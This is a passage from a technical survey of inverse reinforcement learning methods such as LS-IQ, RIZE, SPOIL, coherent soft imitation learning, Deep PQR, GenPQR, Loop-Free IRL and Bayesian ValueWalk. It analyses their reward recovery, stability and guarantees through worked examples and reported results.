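| Clipped targets, terminal value of zero | Between −2 and −6 on average for steps that end the episode | Some runs failed |
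| No clipping, terminal value of zero | Exploded | Results varied widely between runs |

In the failed runs of the second version, the average Q-value of ordinary steps was close to or below that of steps that ended the episode. Falling therefore had about as high a learned value as walking, which is direct evidence for the mechanism in the example. Some runs of the third version performed reasonably well despite enormous Q-values, which is possible because a policy depends only on the differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state.

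Other comparisons are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. One of the two IQ-Learn variants did poorly on the hopper, the walker and a simulated Atlas robot, where falls often end an episode. By contrast, episodes on the ant and the half-cheetah almost always run to the time limit. Al-Hafez and colleagues attribute the poor results to the terminal value.

Even the corrected value can encourage the wrong behaviour. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) used LS-IQ to train a drone to fly fast between obstacles. With a maximum reward of 2, training was unstable because the drone could receive high rewards for reaching terminal states even when dangerously close to an obstacle. They lowered the maximum to 0 and kept the minimum at −2. In a forest with one tree per 25 square metres, their drone flew 40 metres on average, compared with 19 for their LS-IQ baseline. The baseline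 also bootstrapped the terminal value instead of calculating it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lower maximum.

The penalty with equal weights can't produce targets of 0 and −2. The researchers chose these targets to reduce collisions, but IRL is supposed to replace this kind of manual reward design.

### Targets that adapt during training

LS-IQ uses the same two reward targets for every task. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, consider this too rigid and let the targets move. Their penalty is

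c(E_expert[(r − λ_E)²] + E_π[(r − λ_π)²])

where λ_E and λ_π slowly follow the average implicit rewards of the expert and the learner. RIZE also replaces the Q-network with one that predicts the whole distribution of future returns, and uses the mean of that distribution as the Q-value.

Karimi and Ebadzadeh offer a proof that the implicit reward stays between the two targets, but the proof minimises only the penalty. The full objective also raises rewards on expert steps and lowers them on learner steps. With c = 0.1, the value they use on most tasks, the reward that optimises this objective for an action only the expert takes is λ_E + 5. The target λ_E then moves up towards this reward, and the reward can rise again. This stops once the learner behaves like the expert, but until then only the slow target updates restrain it.

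Their experiments on the ant are partly consistent with this. Faster updates to λ_π destabilised training, and a poor starting value for it hurt learning. Faster updates to λ_E did little harm, which the argument above does not explain.

Adding 100 to every reward and to both targets would leave the objective unchanged, so the data do not determine the level of the reward. The level depends on the starting values, which the researchers set to 10 for the expert and 5 for the learner. It matters on tasks that can end, because if the terminal value is zero, positive rewards favour long episodes. This happens to suit tasks where a robot must learn not to fall over.

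On the humanoid, RIZE was the only method tested to reach expert level, and it needed only three demonstrations. IQ-Learn failed in this comparison, although it had nearly matched the expert from a single demonstration in Garg and colleagues' tests. Karimi and Ebadzadeh used the official code, so the conflict suggests that IQ-Learn is sensitive to its settings, though the source of the difference is unclear. One of their main comparisons shows only the top quarter of episode returns, which can hide frequent failures.

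An ablation on the ant with three demonstrations replaced one or both adaptive targets with zero. Adapting only the expert's target worked better than adapting only the learner's, but neither version consistently reached expert level, and both deteriorated over time. The ablations did not remove the distributional network, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

### Changing the policy in small steps

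The difficulty that Moulin and colleagues describe would remain even if every reward were bounded and every terminal value were correct. Suppose the expert turns left 88 per cent of the time, and let q be the Q-value of left minus that of right. Without a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

0.88q − τ log(1 + exp(q/τ))

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, this is a gentle curve with its peak at q = 2. At τ = 0.01, the setting Garg and colleagues used on robots, the peak is at q = 0.02 and the curve bends a hundred times as sharply. A gradient step that suits the first curve would jump far past the peak of the second. At τ = 0 the peak becomes one of the kinks described earlier. Moulin and colleagues argue from the shape of the objective and do not measure how much of IQ-Learn's instability it causes.

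Their alternative, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), instead shifts the policy a little each time it has searched a bounded class for the Q-function that best separates the policy from the expert. The update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(ηQ(s,a))

with a small step size η. Suppose the class allows q to be at most 1 in size, η is 0.1 and the policy starts at 50 per cent. The expert turns left more often, so q = 1, and the odds of turning left rise by a factor of e^0.1, which brings the policy to 52.5 per cent. After about 20 rounds it reaches 88 per cent. From then on, q switches between 1 and −1 as the policy drifts slightly below or above the expert.

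SPOIL's guarantee uses an identity for the gap between the expert's return and the policy's. The gap equals the average, over the expert's steps, of the difference between Q^π(s,a) and the policy's average of Q^π in state s, where Q^π is the policy's true Q-function. Q^π is unknown, but if it belongs to the class that SPOIL searches, the function in the class that makes this average difference largest gives an upper bound on the gap. A policy that makes the bound small must then perform nearly as well as the expert, whatever the reward is.

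This requires "realizability", meaning that the class must contain the true Q-function of every policy, including bad ones. The weighted sums of known features described earlier are the linear case. The assumption concerns the environment and its reward, so the expert may act erratically or even base its actions on past events. Behavioural cloning has guarantees that instead assume the expert's policy belongs to a known class.

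For general function classes, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² in the linear case. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. The theory also doesn't cover the neural version, because it approximates the search for Q with a single gradient step and the policy update with soft Q-learning.

Moulin and colleagues tested the linear version of SPOIL on a random problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. They used two experts that behaved almost identically, one with a simple softmax policy and the other with a three-layer network trained to copy it. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning did much worse when it had to search the class of network policies. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that the problem favoured SPOIL because the environment was simpler than the expert, and they expect cloning to do better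 when the expert is simpler than the environment.

SPOIL's Q-functions can't be used to compute the expert's reward. In the example, the true difference between left and right is 2, but q is always 1 or −1. In the linear version, the weights always have the maximum permitted length, even when the policy almost matches the expert. They point in the direction in which the current policy differs most from the expert, and that direction can reverse from one round to the next.

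### A reward from a cloned policy

Training a reward and a policy together can also waste a good starting point. A policy that begins as a clone of the expert soon gets worse if it first has to optimise an inaccurate reward. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid this by cloning the expert first and then defining the reward as

r(s,a) = α log(π_clone(a|s)/p(a|s))

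where α is a temperature and p is a prior policy that chooses uniformly. The reward stays fixed while reinforcement learning improves the policy. At the start, the clone is already the best policy for this reward if the agent pays a cost for departing from the prior. Watson and colleagues call such a reward "coherent".

With two actions and α = 1, this reward equals the earlier reward, r = log π, plus log 2. For an expert that turns left 88 per cent of the time, the rewards are 0.57 for left and −1.43 for right. If the clone is exact, this reward differs from the true one only by shaping and the constant log 2.

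Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL) improves on plain behavioral cloning in states outside the demonstrations. Its network's predictions return to the prior far from the data, so every action in an unfamiliar state has a reward of about 0. Typical expert actions in familiar states have positive rewards, so reinforcement learning can find the actions that lead back to those states.

Strictly, the shaping argument does not apply to those unfamiliar states. A reward of 0 for every action there corresponds to an expert who would choose at random, but the real expert might have a strong preference. The rule is a sensible way to make a robot return to familiar states, but it assumes a reward instead of learning it from the demonstrations.

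Fixing the reward also doesn't guarantee stable networks. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, found that the network weights in the original CSIL code grew explosively, which slowed learning. They largely solved this by normalising the value network's activations and weights. They also had the network predict values as probabilities over a set of bins.

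They then used the method to improve pi-0.5, a large robot-control model trained by cloning, on six simulated manipulation tasks. It maintained or raised the success rate on all six and reached at least 90 per cent on five. It also outperformed reinforcement learning from sparse rewards, including a baseline that started from the same cloned policy and used the same expert data. On a real robot, it needed less than 30 minutes of practice.

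Scherer and colleagues first used behavioural cloning to train a small network to predict corrections to pi-0.5's actions, but a reward based on those corrections worked poorly. They suspect that the network was modelling pi-0.5's errors rather than the expert's behaviour. The reward worked better when the network learned the expert's whole action and the robot executed the average of the network's action and pi-0.5's.

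### Imitation scores and the recovered reward

The left-right choice has a known reward, so we can calculate what some of these methods would recover from unlimited data. Treat it as a one-step problem at temperature 1, with α = 1 for IQ-Learn and CSIL and c = 0.5 for LS-IQ:

| | Reward for left | Reward for right | Difference | Learner turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
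| IQ-Learn, penalty on expert steps | 0.17 | −1.25 | 1.42 | 81% |
| LS-IQ, penalty on both, softmax policy | 0.19 | −0.79 | 0.98 | 73% |
| CSIL, before further training | 0.57 | −1.43 | 2 | 88% |

Including LS-IQ's correction for the squared term would change its last figure only from 73 to 71 per cent. The mixture penalty makes LS-IQ less accurate than IQ-Learn here, both at imitation and at estimating the reward. A smaller c would reduce the error but widen the range of the rewards and Q-values, which the penalty was meant to limit. CSIL gets the difference right because a single step has no future value to confuse with the reward.

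On the simulated robots, IQ-Learn and LS-IQ usually rank differently than in the table. With 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ matched or beat all the baselines, including IQ-Learn. It did nearly as well when the demonstrations contained no actions, by training a second network to infer each action from the states before and after it. Stability evidently matters more on these tasks than the bias shown in the table.

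These results concern the return of the learner's policy. Al-Hafez and colleagues did not compare LS-IQ's implicit reward with the true one. Karimi and Ebadzadeh plotted RIZE's implicit rewards during training and found that the expert's and the learner's often settled at similar values. They interpret this as a sign of equilibrium, but a reward that was the same for every action would also produce similar values.

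Scherer and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing a reward, because the coherent reward stays fixed while a policy trains on it. They show that this reward helps improve a robot's performance in the environment where the expert was recorded. A heavily shaped reward can do this as well as the true one, or better if it gives earlier feedback. A stricter test would freeze the reward, change the dynamics and train a new agent, as Fu and colleagues did with the disabled ant. In the idealised case above, where LS-IQ assigns 1.96 to every step, the reward would give that agent no basis for choosing between actions.

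## Estimating the policy, then the Q-function, then the reward

Coherent soft imitation learning builds its reward directly from a cloned policy and leaves the state offsets unresolved. An analyst who also has an anchor action can calculate those offsets from the cloned policy. The analyst first fits the expert's policy, then finds the Q-function that agrees with both the policy and the anchor, and then computes the reward from that Q-function. No learner has to compete with the expert, and standard prediction tools can handle each stage.

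In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller proposed this order, which avoids the nested loop of Rust's method. In Kang's account, their approach simulates an agent that always takes the anchor action and adds up quantities calculated from the expert's choice probabilities. The simulation needs a model of the transitions, which is hard to estimate accurately when the state has many variables.

### Deep PQR

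In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) replaced the simulation with neural networks trained on recorded transitions. PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward. As before, a* is the anchor action and k(s) is its known reward.

1. Estimate π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. This is a classification problem. Geng and colleagues use AIRL's adversarial training for it and discard the reward that AIRL learns, but any good classifier would do.
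2. Estimate the Q-value of the anchor action alone, using only the transitions in which the expert took it. The label for each one is y = k(s) + γ[Q(s′,a*) − log π(a*|s′)]. The bracket equals V(s′), because log π is Q minus V. Fit a network to the labels, recompute the labels with the new network, and repeat.
3. Fill in the other actions with Q(s,a) = Q(s,a*) + log π(a|s) − log π(a*|s).
4. Train another network to predict Q(s′,a*) − log π(a*|s′) from s and a. Its output estimates E[V(s′)]. Multiply it by γ and subtract the result from Q(s,a) to get the reward.

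If the policy estimate is exact and the transitions are known, these steps return the true reward, by the anchor-action argument given earlier. Unlike AIRL, the method allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action.

Geng and colleagues compared four methods on simulated data with a known reward, and Deep PQR had the lowest reward error. The test favoured Deep PQR because the simulation satisfied its anchor assumption and violated assumptions that the other methods make. Deep PQR's Q-values were poor early in training, which Geng and colleagues attribute to summing the outputs of three networks.

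Geng and colleagues also applied the method to the decisions of 11 airlines to enter or stay out of 1,770 markets between pairs of cities. The anchor was staying out, with a reward of zero. The five markets with the highest estimated reward for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its biggest hub. When they raised the number of non-stop competitors in each market from 5 to 9, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. They suspect that factors missing from the data distorted this estimate. For example, a route with strong demand would attract both American and its rivals. An anchor doesn't fix this, because it only determines the part of the reward that the choices can't, and here the model of the choices was incomplete.

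### An error in a rare action

The method needs the logarithm of the anchor's probability, which is very sensitive when the probability is small. In the earlier bus-engine example, a replacement costs 3, γ is 0.9, and the manager replaces good engines 5 per cent of the time and worn ones 50 per cent. Suppose the analyst has 100 records of good engines and, by chance, only three of them show a replacement. (A shortfall at least this large happens about a quarter of the time.) The estimated probability is 3 per cent, and the error spreads as follows:

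- −log π(a*|good) rises from 3.00 to 3.51, an error of 0.51.
- A replacement always leads to another good engine, so the same error enters again at every later step. The value of a good engine rises by 0.51/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 5.1, from −0.04 to 5.07.
- The value of a worn engine rises from −2.35 to 2.25, because replacing it leads to a good one.
- The reward for running a good engine rises from 2.02 to 3.01, and the reward for running a worn one from −0.93 to −0.47.

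The rewards change less than the values because the computation subtracts one inflated value from another. But two missing replacements still raised one reward by half.

With only 40 records of good engines, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them shows a replacement. The estimated probability of replacement could then be zero and its logarithm infinite. Geng and colleagues suggest clipping small probabilities, but the threshold then determines the estimated reward. For running a good engine, clipping at 1 per cent gives a reward of 5.1, while clipping at 0.1 per cent gives 9.5.

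Geng and colleagues bound the average reward error by a sum of terms. The term for the policy is 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in any log probability. In the example with three replacements, this term is 10.2, about ten times the actual error in the reward for running a good engine. The other terms come from the networks and the finite number of iterations. A small ε is a strong assumption, because a classifier can be accurate on almost every record and still have a large error in the log probability of one rare action.

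### Policy evaluation with a known reward

With an anchor reward of zero, the equation that determines the soft value is

V(s) = −log π(a*|s) + γ E[V(s′)]

where the average is over next states after the anchor action. Kang calls −log π(a*|s) a "pseudo-reward". Once the first stage has estimated the policy, the pseudo-reward is a known number in every state, and V is the ordinary value of an agent that collects it while always taking the anchor action. The middle stage of this inverse problem is therefore policy evaluation, a standard task in reinforcement learning with a known reward.

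Evaluating only one action makes the problem easier in one respect, because the labels contain no maximum. Geng and colleagues show that the network's errors grow by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ), while the corresponding factor for general fitted Q-learning is 2γ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the second is 198 times the first.

But the middle stage also brings back the deadly triad by combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data. The data are off-policy because the expert does not always take the anchor action. In the bus example, 95 per cent of the recorded replacements are of worn engines, while an agent that replaced the engine at every step would see only good ones.

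Kang gives a minimal example of what can go wrong. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The model has a single weight θ and estimates the two values as θ and 2θ, so its estimates are exact when θ = 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and 99 per cent of the data come from state 1.

Temporal-difference learning, the simplest bootstrapping method, changes θ in proportion to the label minus the estimate, times the state's feature (1 or 2):

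- In state 1, the label is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ and the estimate is θ. The gap is 0.98θ, which contributes 0.99 × 1 × 0.98θ ≈ 0.970θ after weighting.
- In state 2, the label is again 1.98θ but the estimate is 2θ. The gap is −0.02θ, which contributes 0.01 × 2 × (−0.02θ) = −0.0004θ.

The average update is about +0.97θ, so θ moves away from zero whether it starts positive or negative. (Kang writes the update as −Aθ, with A ≈ −0.97.) With a step size of 0.1, θ grows by a factor of about 10,000 in 100 steps. Samples from state 2 would correct the error, but there are too few of them. The update diverges whenever more than about 4 per cent of the data come from state 1.

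The recorded replacements in the bus problem have the same structure. A worn engine leads to a good one, and a good one leads to another good one. A one-weight model with a feature of 1 for worn engines and 2 for good ones would have a coefficient of about −0.74 and would also diverge. Using a separate value for each state would avoid the divergence, but is not an option in problems large enough to need a network.

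### What a target network changes

The usual remedy is a target network. In Kang's example, let θ⁻ be the weight of the delayed copy. Both labels are then fixed at 1.98θ⁻, and training fits θ to them by weighted least squares:

θ = 1.98θ⁻ × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2)/(0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 2²) ≈ 1.94θ⁻

Each regression has a unique solution, but updating the copy and repeating the regression multiplies θ by 1.94 every time. State 1 dominates the fit, so θ moves close to 1.98θ⁻. This nearly doubles the estimate for state 2, which supplies the next labels.

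Kang proves that if each regression runs to completion before the target network is updated, temporal-difference learning is the same as approximate value iteration, which fits a new value function to labels from the previous one. The economists Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed both methods for this type of problem in 2019. The second stage of Deep PQR also works by repeated regression.

Even when the repeated regressions converge, the limit can be wrong. If state 1 in the example instead gives a reward of 1 and supplies only 2 per cent of the data, the true values are 1 and 0, which no θ can match. With the same weighting of the data, the best fit to these values is θ ≈ 0.005, which gives state 2 a value of 0.01. Repeated regression converges to θ ≈ 1.02, which gives state 2 a value of 2.04. Temporal-difference learning without a target network has the same limit. The error comes from fitting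 the model to labels computed from its own predictions, and freezing the labels for a while does not change that.

The limit is correct if the model can represent the true value function and the repeated regression has only one solution. A large network is more likely to meet the first condition, but its regressions are harder to analyse because each may have several local minima. Kang concludes that reward learning should give up bootstrapping and minimise the Bellman error directly. This conclusion is stronger than the example supports, because the staged method can work well when the data cover the anchor's path and the network fits each set of labels closely. The final training loss alone is not enough to check that the network fits each set closely, since a small loss shows only that the network agrees with labels it helped to produce.

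### GenPQR and other normalisations

Deep PQR also wastes data, because its second stage ignores every transition in which the expert did something other than the anchor. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, remove this restriction and allow other kinds of outside information in place of an anchor. Their method, GenPQR (generalized PQR), requires the analyst to know a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

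Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = k(s)

The weights μ(a|s) sum to 1. Putting all the weight on one action, which may differ by state, gives an ordinary anchor. Equal weights and k = 0 make the rewards in each state average to zero. The analyst can also fix the value of a reference policy. This suits medicine, where historical records may show how patients fare under standard care. If a second dataset records average outcomes under the expert's own policy, the analyst can set μ to that policy and k(s) to the average outcome.

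GenPQR starts from the uninformative reward r = log π and finds the shaping that makes it satisfy the condition. After fitting the policy, it evaluates μ as if it were a policy with reward log π − k:

Q_μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − k(s) + γ E[Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q_μ(s′,b)]

Q_μ is not the expert's Q-function. The expert's soft value is minus the μ-weighted average of Q_μ in each state, and the reward is

r(s,a) = Q_μ(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q_μ(s,b) + k(s)

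Every recorded transition supplies a label for Q_μ, whatever action the expert took. No final regression is needed, because Q_μ already includes the average over next states.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data with five actions, giving both the same AIRL policy estimate. The figures are averages over 100 runs:

| Training trajectories | Share of steps with the anchor action | Squared reward error, Deep PQR | Squared reward error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, Deep PQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
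|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor transitions are scarce and nearly disappears when they are plentiful, which is consistent with the discarded data explaining the advantage. These correlations are easier to interpret than most because the true and learned rewards satisfy the same anchor condition, which rules out differences due to reward shaping.

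In a further test with 1,000 trajectories, replacing AIRL with behavioural cloning reduced GenPQR's error from 0.63 to 0.37 and cut the running time by more than 80 per cent. Adversarial training therefore seems unnecessary for the first stage, at least on this problem. The choice of regression method mattered more than van der Laan and colleagues suggest when they call GenPQR effective across estimators. With boosted decision trees instead of a neural network, GenPQR's error was 1.07, worse than Deep PQR's 0.79.

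### What the bounds require

The theory of van der Laan and colleagues separates the two sources of error. In root-mean-square terms, over the state-action pairs in the data,

reward error ≤ (1 + √C₁) × [Q error + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × policy error]

The policy error is in log probabilities. C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to the expert's π(a|s), and C₂ also measures how well the data cover the states that μ visits. If the anchor is an action that the expert takes 5 per cent of the time, C₁ is at least 20, so the first factor is at least 5.5.

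The analysis drops several assumptions behind Deep PQR's guarantee. It requires the log probabilities to be accurate on average, not at every state and action. It applies to any method for estimating the policy or the Q-function, and it covers continuous actions. The regression's function class need not contain every set of labels that can arise during training. Instead, the bound includes a measure of the worst mismatch between the class and the labels.

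This last change does not rule out the divergence in Kang's example, where the two states have equal labels but the model must make one estimate twice the other. If the absolute value of the model's weight is at most M, the mismatch can be as large as 0.98M, nearly half of the largest value the model can output. The bound multiplies this mismatch by 2,000, so it still holds but is too loose to be useful.

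The coverage condition can also fail in simple cases. It requires that an agent following μ for a long time keep visiting every state that appears as a next state in the data. An agent that always replaces the engine never sees a worn one, so C₂ is infinite in the bus problem and the theorem does not apply. The method still gives the right answer there when the probabilities are exact. Averaging over both actions would satisfy the condition, but the analyst would need to know that average.

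Rare actions also still weaken the method's guarantee. To turn a standard guarantee for classifiers into one for log probabilities, van der Laan and colleagues assume that every action has probability at least p in every state, and the policy term in the final bound grows as 1/p². Lowering p from 5 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies that term by 25. Since the error of a typical classifier shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the same guarantee would then require 625 times as much data. This is a worst case, but it means the method has its weakest guarantee for experts who almost always make the same choice.

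### Choosing the smallest reward

An analyst with no outside information can still make the answer unique by choosing the reward with the smallest mean square among all those that fit the policy. The earlier formula writes each candidate as log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which is linear in V, so finding the smallest is a least-squares problem. IQ-Learn with a weak penalty makes a similar choice. Here are the results of three conditions for the bus problem, with the least-squares row weighting each pair by how often the manager visits it:

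| Condition | Run good | Replace good | Run worn | Replace worn | Forecast replacement rate for good engines if they never wore out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing costs 3 | 2.02 | −3 | −0.93 | −3 | 0.7% |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 1.85 | −1.85 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 2.4% |
| Least squares | 0.14 | −2.50 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 6.7% |

All three rewards reproduce the manager's actual choices exactly. The least-squares reward is slightly positive for replacing a worn engine, although replacement costs 3. It also implies that if engines never wore out, the manager would replace good ones more often than the present 5 per cent, even though avoiding wear is the main reason to replace them.

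With least squares, the estimate converges to a single reward function but, as with IQ-Learn's penalty, that function is not necessarily the manager's reward.

### Loop-Free IRL for continuous actions

The staged methods above work most easily with a short list of actions. For a robot arm, actions are continuous, and turning Q-values into probabilities requires an integral over all of them. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* avoids this integral when fitting Q by working with slopes. With a uniform reference policy, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) up to a constant, and V does not depend on the action, so

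∇ₐ log π(a|s) = ∇ₐ Q(s,a)

The gradient on the left is called the score, and a diffusion policy can estimate it. Training such a policy involves adding random noise to the expert's actions and teaching a network to predict the noise from the noisy action. The predicted noise points away from the actions the expert prefers, so reversing and rescaling it gives an estimate of the score.

Suppose the expert's action in some state follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The score at an action of 1.5 is then 2, and matching the slope of Q to the score at every action gives Q(s,a) = −2(a − 2)² plus an unknown constant. But the method can only learn the score of actions with noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would double the variance and halve the score at 1.5 to 1, so training needs low noise. In the smallest of three simulated mazes, increasing the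 noise eightfold lowered the success rate of policies trained on the learned reward from 98 to 68 per cent.

After training the diffusion policy, Loop-Free IRL proceeds in this order:

1. Train a Q-network whose gradient over actions matches the score. An extra term pushes the Q-value of each recorded action above those of nearby actions by a margin of 1.
2. Estimate V(s) by drawing actions from the reference policy and finding the number v for which exp(Q(s,a) − v) averages to 1.
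3. Train an offset network b(s), which adds the same number to Q and V in each state, and then estimate V again.
4. Compute Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each transition and train the reward network on the result.

Each network trains once, on the frozen outputs of the earlier ones. This removes the loop between reward and policy, but it also prevents later stages from correcting earlier mistakes.

The soft model does not include the margin used in the first step. In the normal example, the true Q-value is only 0.5 higher at 2 than at 1.5, and if the expert chooses 1.5, the margin pushes the network to rank 1.5 above 2. In the small maze, halving the margin lowered the success rate from 98 to 57 per cent, and doubling it lowered the rate to 61 per cent.

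Slopes also give little information about how actions that are far apart compare. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left or the right but never steers straight at it, the data show which actions are better within each group, but comparing the two groups requires the slopes in between, where there are no demonstrations. The proof that score matching recovers Q up to an offset that depends on the state applies to a connected neighbourhood of actions.

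The third step estimates the state offsets by least squares. It minimises the squared implied reward over the recorded transitions, with a small penalty on the offsets, and requires the Q-values in absorbing states to be zero. The squared term selects a small reward. The researchers describe it as enforcing consistency with the dynamics, but every choice of offsets is consistent with some reward. The zero requirement fixes the offsets only in absorbing states, not in earlier ones.

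If the Q-value differences are exact and transitions are weighted the same way, this calibration would produce the same rewards in the stop-or-go example as IQ-Learn with a weak penalty, except for the penalty's effect on the offsets. It would therefore also rank going on above stopping, although stopping yields more true reward.

### Speed and reward quality

The researchers tested Loop-Free IRL on three mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand that turns a pen, and Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The eight baselines included AIRL, IQ-Learn, ValueDICE and both maximum-likelihood methods. These are the training times in hours, including the diffusion policy:

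| Task | Loop-Free IRL | Fastest baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 3.2× |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 2.5× |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 1.7× |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 1.8× |
| Push-T | 0.62 | 1.57 | 2.5× |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 2.2× |

This roughly supports the claimed two- to threefold speed-up. When a diffusion policy had already been trained, the method was up to five times as fast as the fastest baseline.

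The researchers tested the quality of the rewards by training new policies on them for the mazes and the kitchen. Loop-Free IRL was best or close to best in most of these tests, but the larger mazes remained hard. With 2,000 demonstrations for each, its success rate was 39 per cent in the medium maze and 31 per cent in the large one. Removing the offset network made results worse on every task where they tried it.

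They also compared learned and true rewards on the same state-action samples, a more direct test than most papers attempt. The average correlation was 0.77 for Loop-Free IRL, 0.69 for the best baseline (online maximum-likelihood IRL) and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Loop-Free IRL had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks. The researchers did not first convert the rewards to a standard form, so these correlations reflect both errors about the expert's preferences and differences due to shaping. If a task's true reward is near zero on most steps, the smallest reward that fits may happen to be close to it, which would raise the correlation without showing that the choice of offsets is right in general.

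The choice of reference policy also affected the results. On the simulated hopper, a normal reference distribution gave a return of 3,868 and a uniform one gave 3,414. On a swimming robot, the uniform distribution did better, with a return of 285 against 208. The researchers acknowledge that demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward. An action may be common because it leads to high reward or because the expert would take it by habit, and the score is the same in both cases.

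## Bayesian methods: a distribution over rewards from a Q-network

The methods so far return a single reward, even when many others fit the demonstrations equally well. Bayesian IRL instead gives each possible reward a probability. The analyst first chooses a prior, which is a distribution over rewards based on how plausible each one is before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the expert's recorded choices under each reward. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior.

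*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) shows why the spread of this distribution can matter. An agent in a small grid can take a shortcut through a cell whose reward it doesn't know, and the only demonstration fits both a good and a bad reward there. If the agent uses the posterior mean, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If it cautiously assumes a reward two standard deviations below the mean, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour.

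An agent that only maximizes expected return doesn't need the spread of the reward distribution. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, prove that the best policy for such an agent is the optimal policy for the mean reward. The spread is useful for avoiding risk and for deciding which demonstration to request next.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

The posterior rarely has a simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir explore it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from one candidate reward to another so that it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The likelihood depends on a candidate's Q-values, so every step requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, saves time by starting from the previous candidate's optimal policy. With deep networks, this is still too slow to be practical. Chan and van der Schaar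 (2021) note in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a DQN can take hours and that a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times.

(These methods assume an expert whose choices follow a softmax but whose Q-values assume the best action at every later step. The largest Q-value therefore replaces the soft value, and shaping still leaves the choices unchanged.)

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by sampling Q-values. Each step of their method, ValueWalk, goes as follows:

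1. Propose a new set of Q-values.
2. Compute the reward of each pair as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′,b)].
3. Evaluate the prior at these rewards and the likelihood at these Q-values.
4. Accept or reject the proposal according to the product.

The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so the sampler can use gradients to make large moves that it still often accepts. These are the seconds needed per effectively independent sample on three grids:

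| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, working with Q-values made sampling about 24 times as fast as using gradients alone. On the smallest grid, the rewards sampled by ValueWalk and PolicyWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

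### The prior under a change of variables

A prior on rewards can't simply be evaluated at the computed rewards and used as a prior on Q-values, because equal volumes of Q-values can correspond to unequal volumes of rewards. The correct density is

p_Q(Q) = p_R(r) × det(I − γP)

where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to each next pair under the policy that Q implies. The determinant is the Jacobian term, which converts one volume into the other.

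In the earlier two-room example with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 if the best action is always to stay and 0.19 if it is always to go. Even with no data, a sampler that left out the determinant would favour rewards for staying by a factor of 19.

Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. This makes sense when the demonstrations are informative enough to identify the policy, because the determinant depends on Q only through the policy and is therefore nearly the same for every Q-function that fits the data. The determinant matters more when there are few demonstrations.

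The Jacobian is unnecessary if the analyst puts the prior directly on Q-values. It is also unnecessary for finding the reward with the highest posterior density, because the search compares densities of rewards, not volumes of Q-values.

With a neural network, the formula does not apply directly, because the number of weights generally differs from the number of rewards. ValueWalk's version for continuous states samples the weights, evaluates the prior at a chosen set of state-action pairs and drops the determinant. This gives extra probability to rewards that more settings of the weights can produce, so the effective prior depends on the network's architecture. The proof that ValueWalk samples the true posterior covers only the tabular version.

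### What more data cannot narrow

Two rewards that differ only by shaping give the data the same likelihood, so observations never change their relative probability. If each of the four rewards in the two-room example has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the original reward is 2.5 times as probable as the shaped one, regardless of how much data is observed.

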